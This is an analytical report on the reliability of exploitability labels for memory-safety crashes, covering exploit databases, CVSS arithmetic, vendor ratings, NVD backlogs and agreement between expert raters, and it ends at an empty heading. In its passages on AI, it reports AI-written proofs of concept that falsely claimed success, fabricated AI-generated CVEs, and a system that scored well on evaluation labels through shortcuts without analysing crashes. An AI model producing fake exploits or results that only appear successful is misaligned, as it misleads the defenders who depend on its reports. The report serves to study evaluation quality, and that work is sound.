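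Entries in several collections may also trace back to a single exploit. Metasploit recommends that new contributors start by converting an exploit from Exploit-DB into a module. A researcher who finds a bug in both collections may therefore count one person's work twice.

### Proof of concept or functional exploit

The code behind an entry can vary widely. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues reproduced CVE-2005-4807, a memory bug in the GNU assembler. Its public proof of concept produces a file that crashes the assembler. The WannaCry worm contained a functional exploit for CVE-2017-0144, a memory bug in Windows. That exploit ran the worm's code on one machine after another and helped shut down more than 300,000 computers.

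CVSS has an optional field for this difference. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* gives the definitions, which changed substantially in version 4.0.

| Version | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.0 | Unproven | No exploit code, or only a theoretical exploit |
| Before 4.0 | Proof-of-Concept | Code that is not practical against most systems |
| Before 4.0 | Functional | Code that works in most situations where the bug exists |
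| Before 4.0 | High | Code that works every time or spreads by itself, or no code needed |
| 4.0 | Unreported | No known public code, attacks or attack tools |
| 4.0 | Proof-of-Concept | Public code, but no known attacks or attack tools |
| 4.0 | Attacked | Reported attacks, or tools that make attacks easier |

A researcher using the older versions of CVSS can count "Functional" and "High" as positive labels. Version 4.0 doesn't allow this, because a bug with a program on GitHub that takes over a machine can get the same value as a bug with one that only crashes it, as long as nobody has reported an attack. A bug can also be rated "Attacked" without any attack if an exploit toolkit includes it, and a Metasploit module would presumably qualify.

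Missing values can also mislead. An undefined maturity counts as "Attacked" when the score is calculated, a rule reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library that computes the scores. Researchers should therefore read the field directly rather than infer it from the score. Akhoundali and colleagues report that few organizations have filled it in so far.

Private exploits are also a problem in the older scheme. VulDB's *Khai thác được*, a guide to the exploitability levels in a commercial vulnerability database, gives a private exploit as an example of "Unproven", so the database can record a bug as unproven even when someone is known to have an exploit for it.

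### The dataset behind Expected Exploitability

Suciu and colleagues combined many of these sources in the dataset for their study of exploit prediction, which covers 103,137 vulnerabilities published from January 1999 to March 2020. Of these, 21,849 had a public proof of concept and 32,093 had evidence of a functional exploit within a year of disclosure. At least 10,244 therefore had evidence of a functional exploit but no proof of concept in the dataset. The label for these vulnerabilities depends on someone's report that an exploit exists.

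The team drew on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| CVSS maturity of "Functional" or "High" at IBM or Tenable | 28,009 |
| Exploit in Metasploit, Canvas or D2 | 2,547 |
| Wording on Bugtraq pages, such as "A commercial exploit is available." | 1,569 |
| Reports of exploitation in real attacks | 4,084 |

The maturity values came from IBM's threat-sharing platform and Tenable's vulnerability scanner because the US National Vulnerability Database doesn't keep that field up to date. The reports of attacks came from security companies and from a list of exploits packaged in the exploit kits that criminals use.

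The bottom three rows add up to 8,200 vulnerabilities, or fewer if some appear in more than one row. At least 23,893 of the 32,093 positive labels (74%) therefore depend on the maturity field alone. Most positives in this dataset mean that IBM or Tenable recorded a working exploit. Checking whether existing exploits worked wasn't one of the study's aims.

Suciu and colleagues call their count a lower bound on the number of exploits available. Some exploits stay secret, and others appear only after data collection ends. The team also kept only evidence they could confirm appeared within a year of disclosure, to simulate what an analyst would have known at the time. If a bug was disclosed in January 2015 and its first exploit appeared in March 2016, the bug has a negative label in the dataset even though it was exploitable all along. The individual sources also have gaps. Symantec's attack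 data, for example, didn't cover Linux.

The lower bound also assumes that the positive labels are right. If IBM or Tenable marked a non-working exploit "Functional", the count is one too high. Outsiders may have trouble checking for such errors, since Akhoundali and colleagues asked for the study's research materials and got no reply.

The team trained a classifier on these labels, using write-ups, details of the vulnerability and the proof-of-concept code, including how complex that code is. An exploit has to trigger the bug first, so a bug that takes complicated code to trigger will probably take complicated code to exploit. A month after disclosure, the classifier had a precision of 86%, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. Severity scores did much worse on the same labels.

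The programming language of a proof of concept also helped predict the label. Of the 1,988 vulnerabilities with a proof of concept in Ruby, 92% had evidence of a functional exploit, compared with 30% of the 2,034 with one in C. The other languages ranged from 29% for shell scripts to 59% for JavaScript. Ruby's rate was high because the team's collection of proofs of concept included Metasploit modules, which are written in Ruby, and a Metasploit exploit also counted as evidence for a positive label. The language therefore partly revealed the label. An evaluator who showed an AI system the published file along with the crash would leak the label in the same way.

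The figures for other languages indicate that treating any proof of concept as a positive label is risky. For C, labeling a bug exploitable because it has a proof of concept would disagree with the functional-exploit evidence in 70% of cases. Some of those bugs probably had exploits that the team's sources missed, but many of the proofs of concept may only crash the program.

### Entries that don't run, or run on one version

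Mu and colleagues tested whether public reports contain enough information to trigger the bugs they describe. They took 368 memory-error bugs in Linux software, 291 with CVE numbers and 77 without, reported over 17 years. Five experienced analysts followed the reports, filling gaps only with preset defaults, such as a Linux release from around the year of the report, and a crash counted as a success.

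Exploit-DB covered 156 of the bugs with CVE numbers, and its entries alone were enough to reproduce 46 of them (29.5%). When the analysts used every linked reference, they reproduced 202 of the 368 bugs (54.9%). They then spent another 2,000 hours debugging the 166 failures and reproduced 151 of them, which raised the total to 95.9%.

Most of the failures had mundane causes. In 74 cases the default way of running the proof of concept was wrong, and the analysts had to correct errors in 33 of the files. Three bugs in a package of basic Linux commands existed only in SUSE's modified version, so a test on Ubuntu would not have triggered them. A researcher who ran each proof of concept once and labeled the ones that didn't crash "not exploitable" would have based at least 151 of those labels on a faulty test of a real memory error. The 353 successes show only that the program crashed.

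Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, found that public reports were hard to use. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities of 32 types, not only memory errors, and directly reproduced 42 (28%). Combining reports from several sources and getting help from language models raised the success rate to 78.7%.

Dang and colleagues also showed that a public proof of concept does not always produce a label. They collected 470,921 reports from 13 platforms, only 18.5% of which had a CVE number. One report appeared three months before its vulnerability received a number, and nobody added it later. The team could match proofs of concept to only 49,667 of 234,982 CVEs (21.1%). The true share of CVEs with a public proof of concept is probably higher, but perhaps not by as much as the unnumbered reports suggest, because more than half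 of all the reports came from the Red Hat and PHP bug trackers. Many entries there may be ordinary bugs that never needed a CVE.

An exploit that works on one version of a program may fail on another that has the same bug. *Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability Exploits* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 259 exploits against 28,150 versions of 128 Java libraries, changing only the library version. To determine which versions were vulnerable, two researchers traced when each bug entered and left the code, and found 14,378 vulnerable versions.

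The unmodified exploits worked on 11,931 of the vulnerable library versions, a recall of 83.0%. They also appeared to succeed on 89 versions that weren't vulnerable, for a precision of 99.3%. In nearly three quarters of the 2,447 misses, the exploit didn't build, often because the library's developers had renamed or moved something it used. Those build failures weren't evidence that the version was safe. The team adapted exploits by hand for 1,885 of the missed versions, which raised recall to 96.1%.

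These were Java libraries, and the bugs did not involve memory safety. Exploits for memory corruption often rely on addresses that differ between builds, which is why Metasploit asks contributors to record those addresses for each target. A recall of 83% is therefore probably optimistic for memory-safety exploits. A positive label should include the version on which someone ran the exploit, and a failure on another version shouldn't count as a negative label until someone has tried to adapt the exploit.

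### AI-written and fake exploits

Publishing an exploit used to take some skill and effort, so even an untested entry suggested that a person had studied the bug. AI has weakened that inference. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, July 2025) warned that repositories were filling with broken, AI-generated proofs of concept.

The security company VulnCheck has measured part of the change, because its staff review public exploit repositories before adding them to its database. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted around 51% of GitHub repositories over the previous couple of years, but only about 45% in 2026 up to mid-August. The most common reason for rejection was that a repository contained no exploit code. Many of these repositories held only an AI-written summary of the vulnerability, which shows only that the CVE attracted attention. The next most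 common reason was AI-written code that looked like an exploit but didn't work.

A rejection rate of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of the resulting labels would be wrong, because fakes tend to appear for well-known bugs that already have a genuine proof of concept. One example is CVE-2026-55200, an out-of-bounds write in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. A valid proof of concept appeared the day after disclosure, and a fake followed. The fake waited for the target to connect back, as though the attack had succeeded, but it couldn't have reached the faulty code because it used no encryption. A researcher who found only the fake would have learned nothing about the bug, even though a genuine proof of concept existed. Peterson notes that many commercial products use GitHub exploits as signs of risk without checking them.

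Sometimes the vulnerability itself is invented. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, investigated CVEs that described use-after-free bugs in SQLite. Berger built the named versions with AddressSanitizer and ran the published proofs of concept, and none caused a crash. Some of the advisories cited functions that didn't exist in the version they named. Of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, 54 were fabricated, though several had critical severity scores. A dataset builder who required both a CVE number and a published proof of concept would still have accepted these bugs as exploitable.

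AI systems also write exploits that falsely appear to succeed. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) had language models write proofs of concept for 20 known Java vulnerabilities. Each program was supposed to print a marker only after checking that the attack had worked. In 338 runs, 116 programs passed the system's checks, but only 65 of them reached the vulnerable code. The other 51 (44%) passed some other way. A success message from an AI-written exploit is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks both that the program reached the vulnerable code and that the attack worked.

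Some public exploits attack the people who run them. Someone copied VulnCheck's scanner for a vulnerability in Juniper equipment, added code that downloads malware and reposted it. Malicious exploits are common enough that *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) presents a tool for finding them on GitHub. A malicious file can also contain a working exploit, so the presence of malware isn't evidence either way about the bug. The risk of malware does make testing every public exploit more dangerous.

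An AI-written exploit proves as much as one written by a person if someone runs it on a stated build and it achieves its stated effect. But trends in the number of public exploits are harder to interpret. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, and same-year coverage rose by 16.5% from the year before. Much of the growth involved AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted public or functional exploit code for 19% of the 21,667 vulnerabilities it collected in the first half of 2026 and described these flaws as immediately weaponizable. That description holds only for flaws whose exploit code someone has tested and found to do more than cause a crash.

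### Why exploits stay unpublished

Fake exploits add false positives, but missing exploits may be a bigger problem for these labels. Criminals have a reason to keep their exploits secret, since publication helps defenders detect and block attacks. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. All of these bugs were exploitable, so label coverage, the share of exploitable bugs that a source marks as exploitable, was only about two thirds for this group. It may well be lower for bugs that attract less attention.

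Other researchers sell what they find. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities, requires sellers to supply a proof of concept (*Getting Into Submitting*). A full exploit can raise the offer but isn't required. A seller may therefore stop at a proof of concept that only crashes the program, and one who writes an exploit may give it to the buyer without publishing it. Even bugs that nobody sells often have a private proof of concept, because many companies require one with a vulnerability report.

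Disclosure policies delay publication too. Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, gives vendors 90 days from first contact before it releases an exploit. AI may be adding to the number of undisclosed bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, published in July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVEs. Some of the rest may be duplicates or minor bugs.

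A quick patch can also remove the incentive to write an exploit, because once most users have updated, an attacker has few targets and a researcher has little to demonstrate. Obscure software may never have offered much incentive. Zero Day Initiative's *Submission Advice for Security Researchers* says that payments depend partly on how widely people use the product.

Some kinds of exploitable bugs are more likely than others to have a public exploit. A bug in a popular server that an attacker can trigger reliably has a good chance of ending up in Metasploit. A heap overflow in a little-used image library might be just as exploitable, but if its exploit works only half the time and nobody will pay for it, the exploit may never appear in public.

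## CVSS and vendor severity as labels

Many bugs with no public exploit still have a severity rating, so a researcher can use the rating as a substitute label. For example, they can label a bug exploitable if its CVSS score is at or above a threshold such as 7.0, where the "High" band begins. But the exploitability component of CVSS describes how an attacker reaches the bug and leaves out what the attacker controls after that.

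### Two crashes with the same exploitability

CVSS belongs to FIRST, an association of incident response teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and NIST's *CVE FAQs* describe its analysts as scoring with CVSS version 3.1. In that version the exploitability sub-score is a product of four terms:

8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* sets the weights:

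| Term | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if an attack can affect more than the vulnerable component. The sub-score ranges from about 0.1 to 3.9.

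Suppose an image viewer has two bugs, and a victim can trigger either one by opening a malicious file. The first makes the viewer read through a null pointer and crash. The second makes it write past the end of a heap block, and the file determines the length and content of the write. FIRST counts a malicious document as local access with user interaction. Neither bug requires privileges or special conditions, so both get an exploitability subscore of 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 1.8. None of the four metrics in that product records whether the bad access was a read or a write, how large it was, or how much of it the attacker controlled.

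The two scores differ only in impact. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as high (0.56), low (0.22) or none (0). For an attack confined to the vulnerable component, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the impact sub-score as 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]. The null-pointer read causes only a high loss of availability, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6. If the overflow lets an attacker run code, all three losses are high, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.9. The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability sub-scores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

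| Crash and the scorer's assumption | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-pointer read in the viewer | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Heap overflow in the viewer, assumed to run code | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Same overflow, assumed only to crash | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Same overflow, assumed to run code after defeating mitigations | 1.0 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Null-pointer read in a server, reached over the network | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

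A scorer who gives the overflow 7.8 must already believe that an attacker could do more with it than crash the viewer, but the label was supposed to be evidence for that belief. FIRST tells scorers to limit impact to a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. A sanitizer report rarely justifies that much confidence, and a scorer who relied only on the report would give the overflow the same 5.5 as the null pointer dereference.

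In the last two rows of the table, a scorer who considers mitigations will give the overflow a lower exploitability score than the null-pointer read, because FIRST lists overcoming advanced mitigations as one reason to rate attack complexity as high, and the null-pointer read has none to overcome. The null-pointer read only stops a server, but it scores 7.5, so a threshold of 7.0 labels it exploitable. That score is reasonable for an administrator who needs the server to stay up, but it doesn't measure whether an attacker could take the server over.

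The weights come from a committee's view of severity, not from data on exploits. According to FIRST, the committee behind CVSS assigned values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity bands and then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores agreed with those bands to within 0.5.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, released in 2023, dropped this arithmetic. It sorts the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, which experts ranked by comparing examples, and takes the score from a lookup table with small adjustments. It no longer has a separate exploitability number. Attack complexity now covers the defenses an attacker must get around, such as randomized memory addresses, while a new term, attack requirements, covers conditions such as winning a race between two threads. Scorers can mark user interaction as passive or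 active, and they rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems. These changes describe the attack in more detail, but the system still has no term for what the attacker controls when memory is corrupted.

### How vendors rate memory corruption

Vendors know their own code and can use facts that CVSS leaves out. Of the main ratings, Microsoft's Exploitability Index, introduced in 2008, is the closest to an exploitability judgment. Microsoft's experts assign one of four values: exploitation detected, more likely, less likely or unlikely. They consider how reliably someone could build an exploit and how attackers have treated similar bugs. All the values are forecasts except "detected", which means an attack has been observed. The forecasts originally covered the first 30 days after a patch. "Less likely" is a poor negative label because it can describe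 a bug with a workable but unreliable exploit.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rates flaws Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. Suciu and colleagues describe the rating as CVSS supplemented by expert assessment of Red Hat's own products. The rating therefore applies to particular builds, as a good exploitability label should. But Red Hat reserves Critical for flaws that a remote attacker can easily exploit without logging in or a user's help, so the overflow in the image viewer could never be Critical, even if the file completely controlled the write.

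Chrome's severity guidelines rate memory corruption largely by where it happens. Corruption in a renderer, the sandboxed process that handles web pages, is normally High. Corruption in the browser process, which is more privileged and has no sandbox, is normally Critical if a web page can cause it. The reporter doesn't have to show that an attacker could run code. A null-pointer access at a small, fixed offset doesn't count as a security bug, because Chrome runs on systems that keep the lowest addresses empty.

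These rules let Google fix dangerous bugs without waiting for someone to write an exploit, but the resulting label adds little beyond the type of bug and the process it occurred in. A policy change can also change the label. Since 2024, Chrome's developers have not treated a use-after-free outside the renderer as a security bug if a defense called MiraclePtr protects the pointer involved. A dataset that spans the change may contain two very similar crashes with opposite labels. Both labels could be right, since MiraclePtr gives real protection, but only if the dataset records which build each crash came from.

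For many Firefox releases, Mozilla publishes an advisory that groups several memory-safety bugs under one CVE number. Mozilla writes that some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption and that it presumes attackers could, with enough effort, have used some of them to run code. The group gets one rating, usually a high one. A researcher who copies a high rating to each crash in the group labels them all exploitable, even though Mozilla only presumed that some of them were.

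The Linux kernel project does not rate the severity of kernel bugs. When it began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it chose not to attach CVSS scores because the harm a kernel bug can do depends on how people use the kernel. Scores for kernel bugs have therefore come from others, such as the NVD, CISA and the companies that distribute Linux, who often have little information beyond the description of the fix.

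Scorers with little information tend to assume the worst. The NVD's published policy has been to score missing details at their worst case, so a vulnerability with no details gets 10.0. This is a cautious choice for patching, but it can give a crash that nobody has examined a higher severity label than one that an engineer has examined and found to be limited.

The fabricated SQLite advisories of July 2026 were close to an experiment on this point. The six that Berger tested had scores from 7.5 to 9.8. Two had 9.8, the score CVSS 3.1 gives when all four exploitability terms and all three losses take their worst values and the attack stays within the vulnerable component. Red Hat first scored one of the six at 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 about a day later. There was no memory corruption to examine, so the scorers can only have been rating the text of the advisories.

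Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, appeared to have rejected the whole batch on July 31. Coopersmith added that most organizations that assign CVE numbers for other people's code rely on the honor system, because they often lack the money or software to reproduce a bug. A dataset builder who downloaded scores a few days earlier and never refreshed them would still have the fake reports, marked high or critical.

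### How the scores did against functional exploits

Suciu and colleagues tested three of these ratings against their record of functional exploits, which ends in March 2020. For each rating, they tried every possible threshold and predicted that all vulnerabilities at or above it were exploitable.

| Rating | Vulnerabilities | Highest precision at any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 exploitability | Those with a score, out of 103,137 | 0.19 |
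| Microsoft Exploitability Index | 1,100 | 0.45 |
| Red Hat severity | 3,030 | 0.45 |

At every threshold, more than half of the bugs each rating flagged had no recorded exploit. Some exploitable bugs also had scores that look too low in hindsight. CVE-2018-8174, an exploitable bug in Internet Explorer, had an exploitability sub-score of 1.6, lower than that of 91% of vulnerabilities. CVE-2018-8440, a Windows bug that attackers exploited within two days of a public proof of concept, scored 1.8, the same as both crashes in the image viewer.

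The maximum precision of 0.19 partly reflects which vulnerabilities had CVSS version 3 scores. At the lowest threshold, the rule flags every scored vulnerability, so its precision equals the share of them with a recorded exploit. Because precision never exceeded 0.19 at any threshold, that share must have been 19% or less, compared with 31% in the whole dataset. CVSS version 3 only appeared in 2015, so the scored vulnerabilities were probably newer than average and had fewer recorded exploits. The maximum alone doesn't show how much more precise the rule was at a high threshold than when it flagged everything.

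Defenders can reply that the ratings were meant to rank urgency. A bug that lets anyone on the internet stop a server deserves a quick patch even if no one could ever run code through it, so its high score shouldn't count as a failed prediction. This is a fair defense of CVSS as a guide to patching, but it strengthens the case against using the scores as exploitability labels, because it means a high score can be correct for a bug that fails the usual definition of exploitable.

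Microsoft's index, which is meant to forecast exploitation, covered the next 30 days, while the test counted exploits that appeared within a year. The longer period gave its "likely" ratings more time to come true, so the difference in time frame can't explain their low precision.

The exploit record was incomplete, so the ratings' true precision could be well above the measured figure. But missing exploits would also have lowered the measured precision of the classifier that Suciu and colleagues built, and it still reached 86% on the same record. Part of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of bugs get recorded exploits. It could also use information published after disclosure, while the ratings stayed fixed.

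CVSS scores also usually arrive too late for anyone who needs labels quickly. Only 9% of scores were available in the NVD on the day of disclosure, whereas 71% of the vulnerabilities with a public proof of concept had that proof of concept by then. Delays in NVD scoring have since become much longer.

### The National Vulnerability Database in late 2026

Until early 2024, NVD analysts scored nearly every CVE themselves, and researchers could treat the database as a single source of labels. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the contract for this work lapsed in February 2024 and processing almost stopped. The backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

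On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every CVE. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three groups that still get full analysis: vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, those affecting US federal systems, and those in software that an executive order defines as critical. The rest enter the database as "Lowest Priority" (NIST, 2026), though users can request an analysis by email. NIST moved backlogged CVEs published before March 1, 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organization that submitted the CVE has provided one.

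In May the inspector general projected more than 60,000 new CVEs for 2026, but Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that the total had passed 100,000. NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year. If it analyzes the same number in 2026, more than half of that year's CVEs would lack NIST's analysis.

Most of these CVEs can still have a score from the submitter or CISA. As of August 2025, nearly 80% of the organizations in the CVE Program included severity scores with their submissions, and CISA scored submissions that lacked one. NIST officials told the inspector general that submitters might give biased scores and that independent checks were valuable, but they offered no evidence of bias. Submitters may also know more than NIST's analysts, who see only public information.

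A "severity" column for 2026 mixes scores from vendors, CISA and NIST, which may follow different conventions. Researchers can keep the sources apart because, since a system update in March 2025, the NVD can show who supplied each entry. Having two independent scores also showed where scorers disagreed, as they often do, but NIST no longer supplies a second score for most new CVEs.

The new priorities also leak information about exploitation into the NVD record. Every bug in the KEV catalog qualifies for NIST's analysis, while most other bugs must meet a different criterion, so having a NIST score is now a sign that attackers may have exploited a bug. A classifier given the NVD record could learn to use the presence of a score and ignore its value. NIST's definition of critical software includes operating systems and web browsers, so kernel and browser crashes will probably be scored more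 consistently than crashes in a small image library. If the dataset builder then fills missing scores with zero, the library's unscored bugs will all be labeled "not exploitable" because of how NIST allocates its staff.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that selective analysis could create a two-tier system and fragment a reference that vendors, insurers and researchers share. In August 2026, NIST issued a request for information to help find a longer-term answer, with responses due October 13. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked, among other things, whether current severity scoring systems are good enough for an environment shaped by AI.

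NIST is also automating the work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool in development that uses AI to help analyze vulnerability records. NIST also planned to present early results from using an AI agent workflow at the NVD in its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), scheduled for September 17. Automation could restore much of the lost coverage, but it would also make the scores harder to use for evaluating another AI system.

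### Matching the score without analyzing the crash

An AI system can match a severity score because it analyzed the crash well or because it learned how people assign scores. *VLAI* (2025) presents a model that predicts severity bands from the text of vulnerability descriptions, with an accuracy of just over 82%. Its training data come from the CVE Program, GitHub's security advisories and notices from vendors such as Red Hat and Cisco. The model never runs a program or analyzes a crash, which is acceptable for a quick severity estimate before an analyst gets to the record. But since a model can reach 82% from text alone, similar accuracy on CVSS labels would be little evidence that another system can analyze crashes. General-purpose language models were probably trained on many of the same public records.

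Labels based on a scoring convention can distort a test. Suppose a test set has 100 crashes, and the convention labels all 40 heap writes exploitable and all 60 stray reads and null-pointer crashes unexploitable. In fact, 15 of the 40 writes and 4 of the other 60 crashes are exploitable. One AI system reads only the first line of the sanitizer report and calls every write exploitable and every other crash unexploitable. Another analyzes each crash and correctly judges whether each one is exploitable. Scored against the labels, the first system gets 100% and the second gets 71%.

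| | Accuracy against the severity label | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| System that reads the first line | 100% | 71% |
| System that analyzes each crash | 71% | 100% |

The better system appears much worse because it loses points on the 25 harmless writes and the 4 dangerous crashes that the convention mislabels, which are the cases where analysis adds information. Training a model on the same labels would teach it to stop making those distinctions.

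The convention can also reinforce itself among human scorers. NIST has graded organizations that submit CVEs by how often their entries match its own. For weakness type, for example, it compared each organization's last 40 relevant submissions with its own analysis and gave the top grade for a match of at least 95%. This encourages consistent records, but it also lowers the grade of an organization that knows more about a bug than NIST and classifies it differently. If an AI tool produces the reference entries in future, human scorers and other AI systems may converge on that tool's scoring patterns.

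Evaluators can look for this by changing a fact that matters to an attacker while keeping the bug type the same. In the image viewer, they could make the overflow always write a single byte into unused padding that the memory allocator leaves after the block. A sanitizer would still report a write past the end of a heap block, and a scorer following convention might still rate the bug 7.8. On an ordinary build the write would damage nothing, so a system that had analyzed the crash should change its answer.

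## Expert judgment and consensus as labels

An expert who traced the image viewer's altered overflow would see that it only ever writes into padding, and could label it harmless regardless of the scoring convention. The main reason to use expert judgments as labels is that experts can examine the individual bug in this way. But the label doesn't show whether the expert spent five minutes reading a description or days in a debugger.

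### How a review produces a label

In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, received an analysis of their code that someone had generated with Mythos Preview. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the analysis listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities, none of which concerned memory safety. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and the rest of its security team examined them for several hours. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already describes the behavior.

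The curl team knew the code, could read the model's reasoning and reached its verdicts as a group. Few reviewers have all these advantages, and many have little time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS, and they reported a median of 5 minutes per assessment. Mu's analysts spent about 12 hours on each of their difficult cases just trying to make the program crash. Five minutes may be enough to classify a bug from its description, but it is too little time to find out what an attacker could do with it.

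Seeing a proposed answer can also influence a reviewer's judgment. In *AEAS* (2025), which presents an automated scoring system, six security professionals each reviewed 25 vulnerabilities alongside scores from the new system, CVSS and EPSS. The systems' names were hidden so reviewers couldn't favor one they already trusted, but they still saw three suggested answers.

Reviewers who disagree may talk until they agree, but that agreement is weak evidence that their judgment was reliable. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of web attacks, documents this unusually well. Three experts first rated the material independently. On one scale their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. It rose to between 0.53 and 0.65 with stricter criteria and eventually reached 0.93 to 0.97. The study treats that last figure only as convergence.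 Its evidence of reliability comes from a fourth expert, who rechecked all 200 entries and reached an agreement of 0.85 on the scale's total score. Readers given only the final labels would not know how hard the experts found the task at first.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. If most cases fall into one category, though, two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

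kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater assigned ratings at random while keeping the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a model and a reviewer each rate 1,000 crashes. Each calls 900 of them high severity, and they agree on 890.

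| | Reviewer: high | Reviewer: lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: high | 845 | 55 | 900 |
| Model: lower | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 89%. By chance, both would rate 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of crashes "high" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% "lower", so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.39. The table shows that agreement is poor on the less severe crashes, where the model picked out only 45 of the reviewer's 100. If each rater had rated half the crashes "high", the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78.

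Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so values from different test sets aren't directly comparable. In its basic form, it also treats a disagreement between critical and high as no less serious than one between critical and low. Kappa can also be near zero without either rating being wrong, for example when the two ratings measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports values of about zero between CVSS, which scores severity, and EPSS, which forecasts attacks.

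### How consistently people score the same bug

Wunder and colleagues gave each of their 196 participants four vulnerabilities to score. Two were out-of-bounds writes, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Chrome, which 99 people rated. For Acrobat, about 60% said the attack was local and 40% said it came over the network. For Chrome, about 70% chose network and 30% local. The majority matched FIRST's guidance both times, but a dataset with one rater per bug would often have recorded the minority view.

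This disagreement would not always change a label. In the image viewer, switching the attack vector from local to network raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8 for an overflow that runs code, and from 5.5 to 6.5 for one that only crashes the program. Neither change crosses a threshold of 7.0. A disagreement about impact would cross it, and an exploitability label depends mostly on impact. Wunder and colleagues didn't test the consistency of impact ratings, because those ratings depend so much on context. Participants complained of missing context 67 times for the impact metrics and only 8 times for the attack vector, so agreement on impact would probably have been worse.

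Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original vulnerabilities, mixed with two new ones, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Of the 27 people who rescored the Acrobat bug, six moved it to a higher severity band and six to a lower one. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people scored, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did somewhat better.

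Organizations also score vulnerabilities inconsistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores of 44,180 CVEs that both the NVD and the issuing organization had rated. For 194 of the 266 organizations (73%), the median CVE differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight CVSS metrics. Some organizations also scored similar CVEs of their own differently. Microsoft had 159 groups of CVEs with the same description, weakness type and product, and the CVSS metrics varied within 75 of them. Microsoft may have had good reasons for these differences that its standard descriptions left out.

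Some disagreements between scorers are legitimate. Zhang and colleagues learned from the scorers they consulted that a company can rightly rate a bug lower than the original project does if it ships the software with extra protections switched on. Averaging the two ratings would give a number that is wrong for both products.

People agree more when they are given the same facts. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people rated threats after two practice examples. The questionnaire specified the system design for each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. The raters matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). These threats weren't memory-safety bugs, and the 92.5% isn't corrected for chance agreement, but the result suggests that unstated assumptions cause much of the disagreement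 in other studies.

### Anthropic's disclosure program

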